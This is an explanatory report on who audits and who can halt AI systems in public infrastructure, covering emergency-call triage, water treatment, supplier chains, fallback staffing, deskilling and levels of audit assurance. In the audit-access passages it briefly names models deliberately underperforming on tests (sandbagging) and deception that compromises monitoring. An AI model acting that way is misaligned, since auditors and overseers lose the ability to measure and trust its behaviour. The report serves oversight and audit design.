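# Who audits the AI systems that public infrastructure depends on, and who may halt them

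## How AI enters public infrastructure, and who is involved

Critical infrastructure means the services and assets whose failure would endanger health, safety or the economy, such as power, water, transport and emergency response. Governments define it differently. The European Union includes physical or virtual assets that are essential to vital societal functions, and a 2022 directive names eleven sectors: energy, transport, banking, finance, health, drinking water, wastewater, digital infrastructure, public administration, space and food (Sharma and Pursiainen, *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, 2026). Because public administration is on the list, an agency that decides who receives a benefit can count as critical infrastructure, just as a reservoir can.

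Engineers have used statistical models and machine learning (software that finds patterns in past data and predicts from them) in these services for many years. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, arrived later, mostly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Who checks an AI system and who can stop it depends more on what the system does and where it runs than on the technique it uses. Some systems control physical equipment, while others sort people or help to decide about them. Others are general-purpose models that run on another firm's computers. Staff use these models through a chat window or through agents, which are programs that can take actions as well as answer questions. In each case, the operator is the body that runs the public service, and the provider is the firm that supplies the AI system under its own name.

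### Control of physical equipment

K-water, South Korea's public water corporation, has published an unusually full account of AI in direct control of a plant. At its Hwaseong works, sensors measure the flow, cloudiness, acidity and temperature of the water and send the readings to the plant's control system. Predictive models compute new settings every one to five minutes, and the control system applies them to valves, chemical dosing and equipment schedules across all eight treatment processes, from intake to ozone. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) contrasts this with the older dosing routine, in which an operator ran a laboratory test, compared the result with a reference table and adjusted the dose by hand. That took more than half an hour when the river changed suddenly. The software sorts the incoming water into one of ten classes, predicts the dose with a model suited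 to that class, including separate models for heavy rain and algae, and doses automatically. The models are fairly small, are not chatbots, and learn from one to three years of plant records.

How far this has spread is less clear than K-water's publicity suggests. Shin, who presented for the corporation, lists 43 metropolitan plants as already established. *AI Water Treatment Plant*, on K-water's website, gives the same 43 as a plan for the end of 2024. The Blue Dot Network, an infrastructure certification scheme, certified the Hwaseong plant in late 2025. Its case study, *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, still treats expansion to 43 plants as a projection, worth about 9.5 billion won a year. That is about $6.8 million at Shin's exchange rate, almost exactly the annual saving Shin lists among the achievements. The saving is therefore probably an estimate, and the plant count comes from K-water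 itself.

Electricity grids are moving the same way, more slowly. Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO), which instructs power stations, wind farms and batteries so that supply matches demand, is working with Tapestry, a project of Google's parent company Alphabet, on software to optimise those instructions. NESO's *The Volta programme* describes a project that will deliver an architecture, a development roadmap and a mock-up of the interface. This is design work, and the software does not yet instruct any British power station.

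The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies advised in December 2025 that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* uses a standard scheme that ranks a plant's computers from sensors at the bottom to business networks at the top. Predictive models typically work in the lower layers and language models in the upper ones. The agencies also note that manufacturers now build AI into some control devices, which may need an internet connection to function, so an operator can acquire an AI system by replacing a controller.

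### Decisions about people

AI used in emergency call handling can do serious harm even though it controls no machinery. Seoul's centre for 119, the fire and ambulance number, has 720 lines, and when a flood or large fire fills them, the remaining callers go into an automated queue. Since March 2025, an AI "callbot" has answered waiting callers during such surges, up to 240 at once. It asks what has happened and where, and connects urgent callers to human staff first. It also looks for clusters of similar calls from one area, which may indicate a larger disaster. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI to Handle 119 Emergency Calls Without Waiting*, the callbot took 11,434 reports in its first four months and classed 2,250 of them, about one in five, as urgent. Most of the danger is to callers wrongly classed as non-urgent, because they wait longer to reach a person.

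The city planned to extend the callbot to some calls in normal times, with a pilot in the second half of 2026. Seoul Metropolitan Government (2025) said that staff would at first monitor the callbot's answers live, and that the city would verify the system's reliability with the Telecommunications Technology Association, a separate technical body.

New Orleans has bought roughly the same kind of product but gives it much less discretion. The city's 911 district, which handles over a thousand emergency calls a day, has used a triage tool from the firm Carbyne for two years. The tool answers only when all operators are busy and a call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported (Tyler, 2026, *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies*). It asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash, and any reply other than "yes" sends the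 caller back to the queue for a human. A caller who says yes is told that responders know about the crash, and can hang up or stay on the line to add something.

Governments also use AI to process benefit claims, support medical care and select tax returns for review. The United States keeps an unusually detailed public count because federal agencies must list their AI uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, a rise of 105% in a year. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives a similar total, but counts 41 agencies and a rise of 69%. Some of the growth reflects better reporting. FedScoop reported that NASA's list grew by roughly 2,260%, to 425 uses, which accounts for at least a fifth of the national increase.

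Agencies marked 445 uses as high-impact, meaning the AI's output is the principal basis for an outcome. At the Social Security Administration, 17 uses, about half of its list, support service delivery and benefits processing. Nearly 60% of all federal uses with a known status were still pilots or not yet deployed. The inventory is a poor guide to how much any service depends on AI, because each entry counts equally, whether the tool drafts emails or flags claims for investigation.

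### General models behind staff tools

The California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid, has to check many requests to take power lines and generators out of service for maintenance. A wrong entry can distort the studies that keep the grid reliable, so engineers validate each request against internal records and simulations. In 2025 the operator began a pilot of Genie, a chat tool from the supplier OATI that uses a large language model. An engineer can ask which maintenance requests might limit a particular transmission path tomorrow. The tool searches past requests and operating procedures, gives the relevant passages to the model and returns an answer with references. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, is meant to reduce invented answers.

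Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, writing for the grid operator in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, say that the tool will only advise staff, who will keep the final decision. They name OATI but describe the model only by comparing it with the one that powers ChatGPT, so the public cannot learn from the announcement whose model helps to vet Californian grid maintenance.

"Advisory" describes one of several positions that a person can occupy, of which Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four. In full automation, nobody takes part in routine decisions. With a human on the loop, the system acts and a supervisor can override it. With a human in the loop, the system cannot proceed until someone approves. A human in command sets the goals and limits within which the system works. The difference between the middle two matters most for halting, because a system that needs approval stops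 if the approver walks away, while a supervised system keeps running. Sharma and Pursiainen would keep approval for high-consequence decisions and accept supervision for steady operation. They also allow full automation where people are too slow, as in balancing electrical load within milliseconds.

### The chain behind one emergency call

Few public bodies build and run their AI systems entirely by themselves. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed federal AI uses for which agencies disclosed the system's origin. At Hwaseong, the lead contractor, BizData, headed a group of 16 smaller firms. Using a hosted language model adds more suppliers to the chain, as a hypothetical case shows.

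A hypothetical ambulance service covers a region of towns and countryside. When someone calls, triage software transcribes the conversation, suggests follow-up questions to the call-taker and assigns the call a priority. A human dispatcher sends vehicles in order of priority. The service, as operator, bought the software from a specialist firm, the provider. The provider built it on a general-purpose language model from another company, the model developer, and rents access to that model from a cloud host, whose data centres do the computing. The call-takers still know the older method, a set of printed question cards. The arrangement is ordinary, and Seoul's callbot is a similar real system, though Seoul uses it only during surges.

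Suppose a man calls because his mother has collapsed. The operator's telephone system passes the audio to the provider's software, which turns it into text, adds instructions and the triage rules, and sends all of this (the prompt) to the cloud host. The host runs the model and returns its output. The provider's software converts that output into a priority, which appears on the dispatcher's screen a moment later.

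Each party has different information about a call. The operator has the recording, the priority and, most importantly, what was actually wrong with the patient, which it learns some hours later. It sees the prompt only if its contract says so. The provider sees prompts and outputs, knows which model version it is using and can compare calls across all its customers, but it learns what happened to the patient only if the ambulance service tells it.

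The model developer may see nothing of how its model is used. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents out models from many developers through its Bedrock service. *Data protection*, a page of the Bedrock documentation, explains that AWS copies a developer's software into accounts that AWS owns. The developer cannot enter those accounts, so it has no access to the logs or to customers' prompts and outputs. (AWS calls the developer the "model provider", which is different from the provider in the ambulance case.) However, under one setting described in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS may keep a customer's data and share it with the developer, and certain models are available only to customers who accept that setting. In the ambulance case, the cloud account belongs to the triage firm, so the firm decides whether to accept that setting for data from other people's emergency calls.

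The host also mostly leaves the content alone, but it may inspect it in some cases. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may run automated checks for breaches of its own terms or the developer's, and in limited circumstances may store or review inputs and outputs. Calls to an ambulance line routinely describe overdoses and stabbings, and an automated filter could plausibly mistake some of these descriptions for misuse.

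The power to switch things off follows a different pattern. In the ambulance case it falls out roughly like this:

| Party | Its switch | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (ambulance service) | Sends calls past the software, straight to call-takers with question cards | AI triage in this one service |
| Provider (triage firm) | Disables the product, or blocks the model in its cloud account | AI triage for one customer or for all of them |
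| Cloud host | Suspends the provider's account, or stops offering the model | Everything in that account, or every customer's use of that model on that host |
| Model developer | Withdraws the model under its contract with the host | Eventually, every product on that host that relies on the model |

The further a party is from the ambulance service, the more other services it is likely to take down by switching off the model. The provider can switch a model off. AWS re:Post's *Implementing DeepSeek AI model restrictions across your AWS organization* explains how a customer can block a given model throughout its organisation, although the method does not cover models that the customer has imported itself. The developer has the least power to halt the model in the short run, because the running copy is in someone else's account. If the provider had bought access directly from the developer,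 the developer would also be the host and could cut off the service at once.

Operators can turn off AI features themselves only if someone has planned for it. CISA and its partners advise operators to sign contracts that set the conditions for disabling AI features and give the operator control over doing so. They also advise asking whether a product can run on site without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud. They add that a foreign supplier may have to follow its own government's directions, even against the customer's interests.

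### Finding out and stopping

An auditor is independent of the work it examines. It compares a system with stated criteria and reports a conclusion. A halting authority has the legal power to order a running system to stop, in part or entirely. The two are often different bodies. Blue Dot Network examined and certified the Hwaseong plant, but K-water runs the pumps. Brookings, a think tank, found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact federal uses of AI lacked some of the required information about how agencies were containing the risks, but it had no power to withdraw any of those systems.

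In the ambulance case, the legal power to order a halt and the technical means to carry it out may also lie with different parties. An auditor would want patient outcomes from the operator, prompts and version records from the provider, and perhaps logs from the host. A health regulator that received a damning report might have authority over the ambulance service but not over the other three firms. It could order the service to stop using the software, but it would then need to know whether the call-takers with their question cards could answer every call that night.

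## When a service cannot run without its AI system

Suppose a regulator orders the hypothetical ambulance service to stop using its triage software tonight. If the call-takers can keep up using their question cards, calls take a little longer. If they cannot, the software is load-bearing, meaning that removing it would push the service below its minimum acceptable level before a substitute could take over. The substitute, called the fallback, may be people, older software or a second supplier.

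A service can sometimes run without its AI system even if that system is important, expensive or popular. Thousands of civil servants may use the same chatbot to draft letters, but they can write the letters themselves if it disappears. The Californian grid operator's Genie tool searches maintenance records that engineers could still search without it. When the New Orleans crash tool is switched off, callers wait for a person, as they did before the city bought it. But a waterworks may be unable to run without a small, inexpensive dosing model if nobody on the night shift can dose the water by hand when the river turns muddy.

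An AI system can be labeled "high-impact" in the US federal inventory even if the service it supports can run without it. For example, a tool that picks new benefit claims for investigation could be high-impact but stay off for a week without much harm, as long as existing payments continue.

### Measuring dependence

Whether a service can keep running when its AI system stops depends on how much work it can do without the system, how long the fallback takes to start, and how long the work can safely wait. It also depends on how many other services would need the same fallback at the same time.

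For a single service that handles a queue, let D be the demand per hour, F the hourly capacity without the AI system, and T the number of hours before the fallback is working. If D is larger than F, the queue when the fallback starts is (D − F) × T. The system is load-bearing if that queue is longer than the service can tolerate, so somebody has to set that limit as a number in advance.

Services differ in how much delay they can tolerate. A benefits office can often leave a new claim for days, while an ambulance line has minutes. People are too slow to take over the balancing of electrical load. Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation there only where the system works within fixed safety constraints and has its own fallback mechanisms. They also point to international technical guidance on surrounding AI-controlled equipment with safety functions that do not use AI. Where people cannot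 take over, engineers must install an automatic fallback before the AI system is halted.

### The ambulance service at its busiest hour

In the hypothetical service, eleven call-takers are on duty. Each handles 12 calls an hour with the triage software and 6 with question cards. At the busiest time of day, 120 calls arrive per hour. The service can bring in nine more trained people, but they take two hours to reach their desks.

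| Situation | Calls arriving per hour | Calls staff can handle per hour | Waiting calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, AI on, 11 staff | 120 | 132 | No lasting queue |
| Peak, AI off, 11 staff | 120 | 66 | Rise by 54 an hour |
| Peak, AI off, 20 staff | 120 | 120 | Stay at 108 |
| Night, AI off, 11 staff | 40 | 66 | No lasting queue |

After two hours, 108 calls are waiting. The nine extra staff raise capacity to 120 calls an hour, which equals the number arriving, so the queue stops growing but does not shrink. Someone who rings then waits about 54 minutes if the service answers calls in order. Once demand falls to 90 calls an hour, the twenty staff clear the queue in a little over three and a half hours.

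If a ten-minute wait is acceptable, the queue can hold eleven calls at the manual pace. It reaches that length about twelve minutes after the halt, long before the extra staff arrive, so the service clearly depends on the software at peak times. At night, with 40 calls an hour, the same halt is harmless as long as all eleven people are still on duty. A night shift of six could handle only 36 calls an hour, and a queue would slowly form.

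A queue of calls remains when the software comes back on. If peak demand continues and the nine extra staff go home, the original eleven shorten the queue by only 12 calls an hour and need nine hours to clear it. If the extra staff stay and use the software too, all twenty clear it in under an hour.

These figures are averages. Calls arrive in bursts, and people who give up may ring again, so a service with just enough capacity for the average number of calls would probably do worse than the table suggests.

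### How a useful tool becomes load-bearing

Before the ambulance service bought the software, it needed twenty call-takers to handle 120 calls an hour. All twenty were still there on the day the software arrived, so the service could have switched it off at any time. Once the service let nine of them go, it could no longer run without the software. An auditor who compared the software before and after those departures might find no difference, because the change was in staffing.

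Savings of this kind are often the reason for buying the system, so the dependence may appear in the budget as a success. The service can keep some of the savings and still be able to halt the AI system, but it has to pay for standby staff and their training.

Older equipment disappears for similar reasons. Maintaining two systems costs more than maintaining one, and each update to the new system can break its connection to the old. Even if the older method is kept, it may work worst when the service needs it most. At Hwaseong, for example, dosing by hand was slow when the river changed suddenly, which was also when a wrong dose was most likely.

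### Whether people lose the skill

People can serve as a fallback only if they can still do the job. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. Automating a process leaves people with the hardest tasks and gives them too little practice to stay good at them. It also makes them monitor a machine that rarely fails, which people do badly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of research on people working with AI, applies her account to current systems.

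The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that may become cancer. Software can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 doctors in Poland before and after their clinics introduced such software, and counted only the 1,443 procedures performed without it. The share of these procedures in which the doctor found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cautions that studies of this design do not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

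Doctors might have found fewer growths even without the software, because their workload increased. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived.

A Norwegian trial came closer to testing a halt, because the researchers withdrew the AI software after doctors had used it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 doctors and 5,013 procedures, performed first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which a doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more. Among the six experienced doctors, that share was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Among the seven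 less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and doctors, the less experienced group's before-and-after difference almost disappeared.

The Norwegian result is only partly reassuring. The range of uncertainty for the experienced doctors still includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, and the study had no comparison group that never used the software. The doctors also handled the camera and inspected the bowel themselves throughout, so they continued to practise most of the skill.

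Randomised experiments outside medicine give stronger evidence of cause but cover much shorter periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes experiments with 1,222 people who did arithmetic or reading tasks. Those who had an AI assistant and then lost it performed worse, and gave up more often, than those who never had one. The effect appeared after only 10 to 15 minutes. The participants may have been trying less hard rather than losing skill, since people don't forget arithmetic that quickly.

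People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the manual skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers with AI access showed less mastery of an unfamiliar software library. It also cites work by Bastani and colleagues in which unrestricted AI help improved high-school students' practice scores but lowered their later unaided scores. An AI tutor designed to guide the students largely avoided this harm. These results do not establish lasting skill loss, and another study the paper cites, by Karny and colleagues, detected no decline after the help ended.

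For an ambulance service, the danger is probably greatest among staff hired after the software arrived, who may never have handled a busy shift using cards. None of these experiments took place at a dispatch desk or in a control room, so a service should test its own staff. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* recommends scheduled manual practice, as airlines require of pilots, and says regulators should set standards for maintaining competence.

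The hypothetical service has enough staff for such practice. If one of the eleven call-takers always works with cards, the group can still handle 126 calls an hour, just above the peak. With two on cards, capacity falls to 120, which only equals the peak.

### When many services share one supplier

The ambulance service's nine extra staff might come from a regional pool. If three services of the same size use the same triage firm and its product fails at peak time, they need 27 people from a pool of nine. Each service may have an adequate plan on paper and still find that its neighbours have counted on the same people. Similarly, a second supplier's software could fail along with the first if both products run on the same model or in the same data centre.

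The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 is the standard example of shared dependence, although an ordinary software fault caused it. CrowdStrike, an American security firm, sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers, which crashed, and many could not restart. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines failed, less than 1% of all Windows computers. But they were concentrated in large organisations, and airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed appointments and some American 911 centres lost service. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed machines one at a time, which took some organisations days.

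A hospital could have carefully removed CrowdStrike's software and kept treating patients. When the software failed, it still stopped hospitals, because it ran deep inside computers they needed. An operator's list of load-bearing systems should therefore include any component whose failure can bring the service down, even if the service could run without it.

On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services in northern Virginia disrupted online services around the world for much of the day, including those of Britain's tax authority. British taxpayers had little reason to know that they depended on computers in Virginia. Two automated processes had interfered with each other and left a central database service without a working internet address. The automation could not correct the error, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

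Shared dependence on AI models is harder to measure, because suppliers often do not disclose whose model they use. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Darren Guccione, who runs the security firm Keeper, says smaller companies are especially likely to depend on the same leading models. He advises organisations to list where their essential work uses models and who supplies them. ITPro also cites a survey by Kiteworks, a software company, in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisations had no tested means of shutting down an active AI agent in real time. Both firms sell security products and could benefit from concern about these risks. The survey figure is about stopping an agent, which is different from keeping the service running afterwards.

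### Legal duties to keep a fallback

Financial firms in Europe have the most detailed duties. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a regulation adopted in 2022, covers computer services in general without singling out AI. A bank that relies on a hosted language model for an essential function would ordinarily have to treat it like any other outside computer service.

DORA covers most of the quantities in the dispatch calculation. Firms must analyse how a severe disruption would affect them and set recovery times for each function. They must test their continuity plans at least once a year. All but the smallest must keep spare computing capacity and practise switching to it. For services that support critical or important functions, firms must have a documented and tested plan for leaving a supplier without disrupting their business or reducing the quality of service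 to clients.

The regulation also requires a firm to consider, before signing a contract for such a service, whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already depends on it elsewhere. European financial supervisors can designate a supplier as critical to the whole sector, taking into account how many firms rely on it and how hard it would be for them to switch. A single ambulance service or bank could not easily gather that information.

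Exit plans are less useful in a sudden halt. DORA requires contracts for critical functions to include a transition period, during which the old supplier keeps providing the service while the firm moves. This helps when a contract ends in an orderly way, but if the system has to stop immediately because it is giving dangerous answers, or if the supplier withdraws it, the firm needs the spare capacity and the practised switchover instead.

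Montana came close to imposing a similar duty, in effect requiring operators of AI-controlled infrastructure to keep their facilities from depending on AI systems. The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), as introduced, required an operator to be able to disable the AI system's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". The operator also had to test a plan for running the facility without the system and review that plan each year.

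Legislators removed both requirements before the governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires only a "reasonable" risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework. The operator may write the policy after the system is running, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The duty also covers fewer systems than it did in the original bill. It applies to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which the Act does not define.

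The shutdown requirement was removed before the bill passed, as MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports. But Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still lists the signed bill under a title about "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure", so readers could easily mistake the original version for the law.

California's SB 833, which never became law, would have required state agencies that run critical infrastructure to have a person monitor their AI systems in real time and approve each proposed action before the system carried it out. It would not have required them to maintain a fallback. The state senate passed the bill on 3 June 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025). The text last changed on 17 July 2025, and legislators held the bill in committee on 13 August 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 833*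 (2025).

The exceptions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 833* (2025) show how dependence on an AI system can weaken oversight of it. The March text exempted existing systems critical to state infrastructure if human oversight would cause an immediate pause that destabilised them. The July text replaced this with a narrower exception. An agency could review a system's actions periodically, rather than approve them in advance, if its own oversight staff judged prior approval "substantially disruptive" to the system's operation. The agency still had to monitor the system live.

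Such an exception is sensible because requiring a person to approve every adjustment to a power grid would be impractical. But the harder a system is to interrupt, the less approval the agency needs. A requirement like the one Montana dropped, to build and test a fallback, would have reduced the need for the exception over time.

### Does anyone control a system that nobody can afford to stop?

One might argue that nobody controls an AI system that a service cannot run without. On this view, controlling a system includes being able to stop it, and people cannot really stop a system if the consequences would be unbearable for them. Stopping a system that a service depends on would have unbearable consequences for everyone, so nobody would control it.

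Controlling a system mostly depends on being able to stop it, though there are other ways to control it. An ambulance service can change the triage rules, restrict the software to certain calls or require a person to approve its priorities. These powers are weaker if no one can enforce them by switching the software off. They also require people who can judge the software's output. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites Ben Green's 2022 survey of 41 government policies on human oversight of algorithms, in which he concluded that people largely cannot provide the oversight such policies require.

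The claim that a halt would do unbearable harm is weaker, because it leaves out the harm of keeping the system running. A halt at the peak leaves 54 more callers waiting each hour, but if the software is wrongly marking cardiac arrests as minor cases, leaving it on may kill more people than the queue would. A halt is still possible when it would do great harm, but whoever orders it needs a stronger reason and, where there is time, better evidence.

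Most services do not face this problem most of the time. The ambulance service can stop its software at night without causing a queue. If a defect can wait two hours, managers can call in the nine extra staff and halt the software when they arrive. Twenty people with cards can then handle the peak demand of 120 calls an hour.

A partial halt, such as turning off the software's priorities but keeping its transcription, also helps. If each call-taker could then handle 9 calls an hour, a figure assumed for illustration, eleven people would handle 99. The queue would grow by 21 calls an hour instead of 54, so the service would have more time but still need more staff.

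These replies fail when several things go wrong at once. The defect may be too dangerous to leave for two hours, while demand is at its peak and neighbouring services have lost the same supplier. Every available choice could then cost lives, and the argument is nearly right about such an emergency. It is less convincing about the preceding years, when managers decided how many staff to keep and whether to practise with the cards.

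The ambulance service may no longer be able to stop the system in practice, but companies with much less at stake still can. The triage firm or the cloud host could switch the software off in a moment, and neither would have to answer the waiting calls.

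## What counts as an audit of an AI system

An ambulance service that would find it very hard to stop using its triage software needs to know whether the software works before relying on it. The provider has run tests, the model developer has published safety results, and a consultant may have issued a certificate, but possibly none of these is an audit.

An audit starts with criteria stated in advance. For the triage software, one criterion might be that it gives top priority to at least 99% of calls about patients who turn out to be in cardiac arrest. The auditor then collects evidence, such as recordings, the priorities the software assigned and the hospital's diagnoses. The auditor must be independent of the people who built, sold or operate the software, and must report a conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit in similar terms, but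 includes an organisation's activities, records and claims as well as its technology.

That definition doesn't oblige anyone to respond to the audit, and a public service needs someone who must. If the auditor finds that the software misses 4% of cardiac arrests, the operator or the provider should have to correct it, restrict its use or explain in writing why it should stay on. For example, no US agency had to answer Brookings' finding about missing risk information.

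### Checks that resemble an audit

Testing measures how a system behaves under chosen conditions. The triage firm might play a thousand old calls to its software and count the errors. An auditor can use those results as evidence, but the firm chose the calls and can withhold bad results.

Certification produces a mark that buyers rely on without reading the evidence behind it. The mark may be based on an audit or only on the manufacturer's word. Brundage and colleagues describe how European manufacturers declare their own compliance for many products, while an accredited outside body must review the design of high-risk products and test them.

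Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as observing a system's behaviour and outputs against benchmarks such as performance thresholds or legal standards. Its examples include a radiologist who corrects a single AI-written report, a designer who watches for declining accuracy over many cases, and a compliance officer who can order retraining. All three can intervene, whereas an auditor usually only reports. They may also work for the hospital that uses the system. A senior radiologist employed there may prevent a great deal of harm by reviewing colleagues' AI-assisted diagnoses, but cannot give outsiders independent assurance about the hospital.

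A regulatory inspector has legal power to enter, demand records and sometimes impose penalties, while a private auditor usually has to negotiate access in a contract. An inspection can also be an audit if the inspector applies stated criteria and reports a conclusion, but many inspections check only for particular breaches.

Accident investigators start with the harm and work back to its causes. They may find that a system met every criterion but that the criteria were wrong. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, wants AI companies to log cases in which their agents misbehave and to investigate the most serious ones. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it.

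### What the auditor is allowed to see

An auditor with black-box access, the most limited kind, can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. Suppose an auditor plays 300 recordings of real cardiac arrest calls to the triage software, and it gives all of them top priority. The auditor can then be about 95% confident that the software misses fewer than 1% of such calls, because if it missed 1%, it would have only about a 5% chance of catching all 300. This result applies only to the version tested and to calls like those in the sample, so it reveals little about callers with strong accents if the sample contains none.

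*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit requires at least black-box access. Such access yields concrete evidence about the particular system, lets auditors repeat queries easily, and works regardless of the technique the system uses. It also avoids some of the risks of deeper access, such as exposing trade secrets.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors of the most advanced models, who then worked mainly from outputs, needed more access. With access to a model's internals, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), an auditor can search more efficiently for inputs that make it fail, look for the causes of a failure, or train the model further to see whether it has abilities that ordinary questions do not bring out. The paper also argued that auditors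 should see information from outside the model, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. The two papers are compatible, since evidence can be necessary for an audit without being enough.

An auditor most needs to see a model's internals when the model might behave differently because it is being tested. Models can deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, and an auditor who sees only the answers may not notice. For the ambulance service, other records are often more useful, because a model's internals don't show how long callers wait.

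Training records can show whether the developer trained the model on the questions the auditor planned to ask, which would make a good score meaningless. They can also show that the training data included few rural calls, but not how the finished system behaves. Operating logs record what the system did in service, which version was running and how often staff overruled it. An auditor who relies on logs has to know that they are complete and that neither people nor the system could have altered them. Interviews can reveal that call-takers ignore the software on night shifts because they don't trust it, contrary to the manual. But staff may be mistaken or afraid of their employer, so interviews are a poor way to measure error rates.

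Deeper access creates security and privacy risks. A stolen copy of the weights would be valuable to a competitor or a hostile government, and recordings of emergency calls are private. To reduce these risks, auditors can work at the company's offices or on devices that it supplies and secures. The arrangement should also stop the company from watching the tests, since it could tune its software to the 300 recordings if it knew what they were.

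Late in 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators still had only black-box access. Some have since obtained more access. METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. It could read the models' chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem) and review unpublished evidence from the companies. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR made public.

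### How much confidence an audit gives

Two audits of the same developer may differ greatly in depth, and a reader who sees only the conclusions may not be able to tell. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length and cost | What the auditor works from | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
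| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Outputs from several model versions, some internal documents, the company's own statements | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some internals, samples of training and testing logs, interviews, repeats of the company's tests | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
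| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

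At AAL-1 the auditor takes much of what the company says at face value. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other industries would not call this an audit. They include it because it gives outsiders better evidence than a company's own assessment, and they count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the earliest examples. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers near the technical frontier and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for those at the frontier. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-year with investment, and AAL-3 possibly in early 2027.

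The levels measure confidence in the conclusion. An auditor could reach AAL-3 and conclude, with great confidence, that a company's safeguards are terrible. So a provider that advertises "AAL-3 audited" software without stating the conclusion tells its customers very little about safety.

The framework also deliberately leaves out companies that only use other firms' models. An ambulance service would probably never commission a $300,000 examination of a language model, and it makes sense for one auditor to examine the model for everyone who depends on it. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that uses another firm's model is fully credible only if someone has also audited that model. But an AAL-4 audit of the developer would not show whether the ambulance service's call-takers can still use their question cards.

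### The same model in two control rooms

An audit of a triage model would give the same result for two ambulance services that use identical software, even if staff at one catch far more of its errors. Suppose the software wrongly gives a low priority to 2% of cardiac arrests, and each service handles 500 arrests a year, so the software gets ten wrong at each. At the first service, a call-taker listens to every call and catches nine of the ten errors. The second has cut its staff, and dispatchers follow the priority on the screen, so all ten patients wait.

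Conversely, a provider can make a weak model fairly safe by restricting what it does. The New Orleans crash tool asks only one question, so a speech recognition error can cause harm in few ways. The same model would be far more dangerous if it ranked every emergency in the city.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about a whole organisation from one part of it. An auditor might examine a developer's best-known product and miss a riskier one that the developer uses internally, or approve each component separately and overlook what happens when they work together. For a public service, an audit has to include the people, the telephone system and the fallback as well as the model.

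A service can also change after the auditor leaves. The developer may release a new model version, or the provider may rewrite the instructions sent to the model with each call or loosen a filter. Any of these changes can alter which patients come first, even if the ambulance service has changed nothing. Brundage and colleagues warn that findings can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the model version, settings and conditions on which it depends, and to lapse automatically when any of these changes materially. Managers' decision-making changes slowly, so an auditor could review it once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would call for a separate review, and software could monitor continuously for small changes in behaviour.

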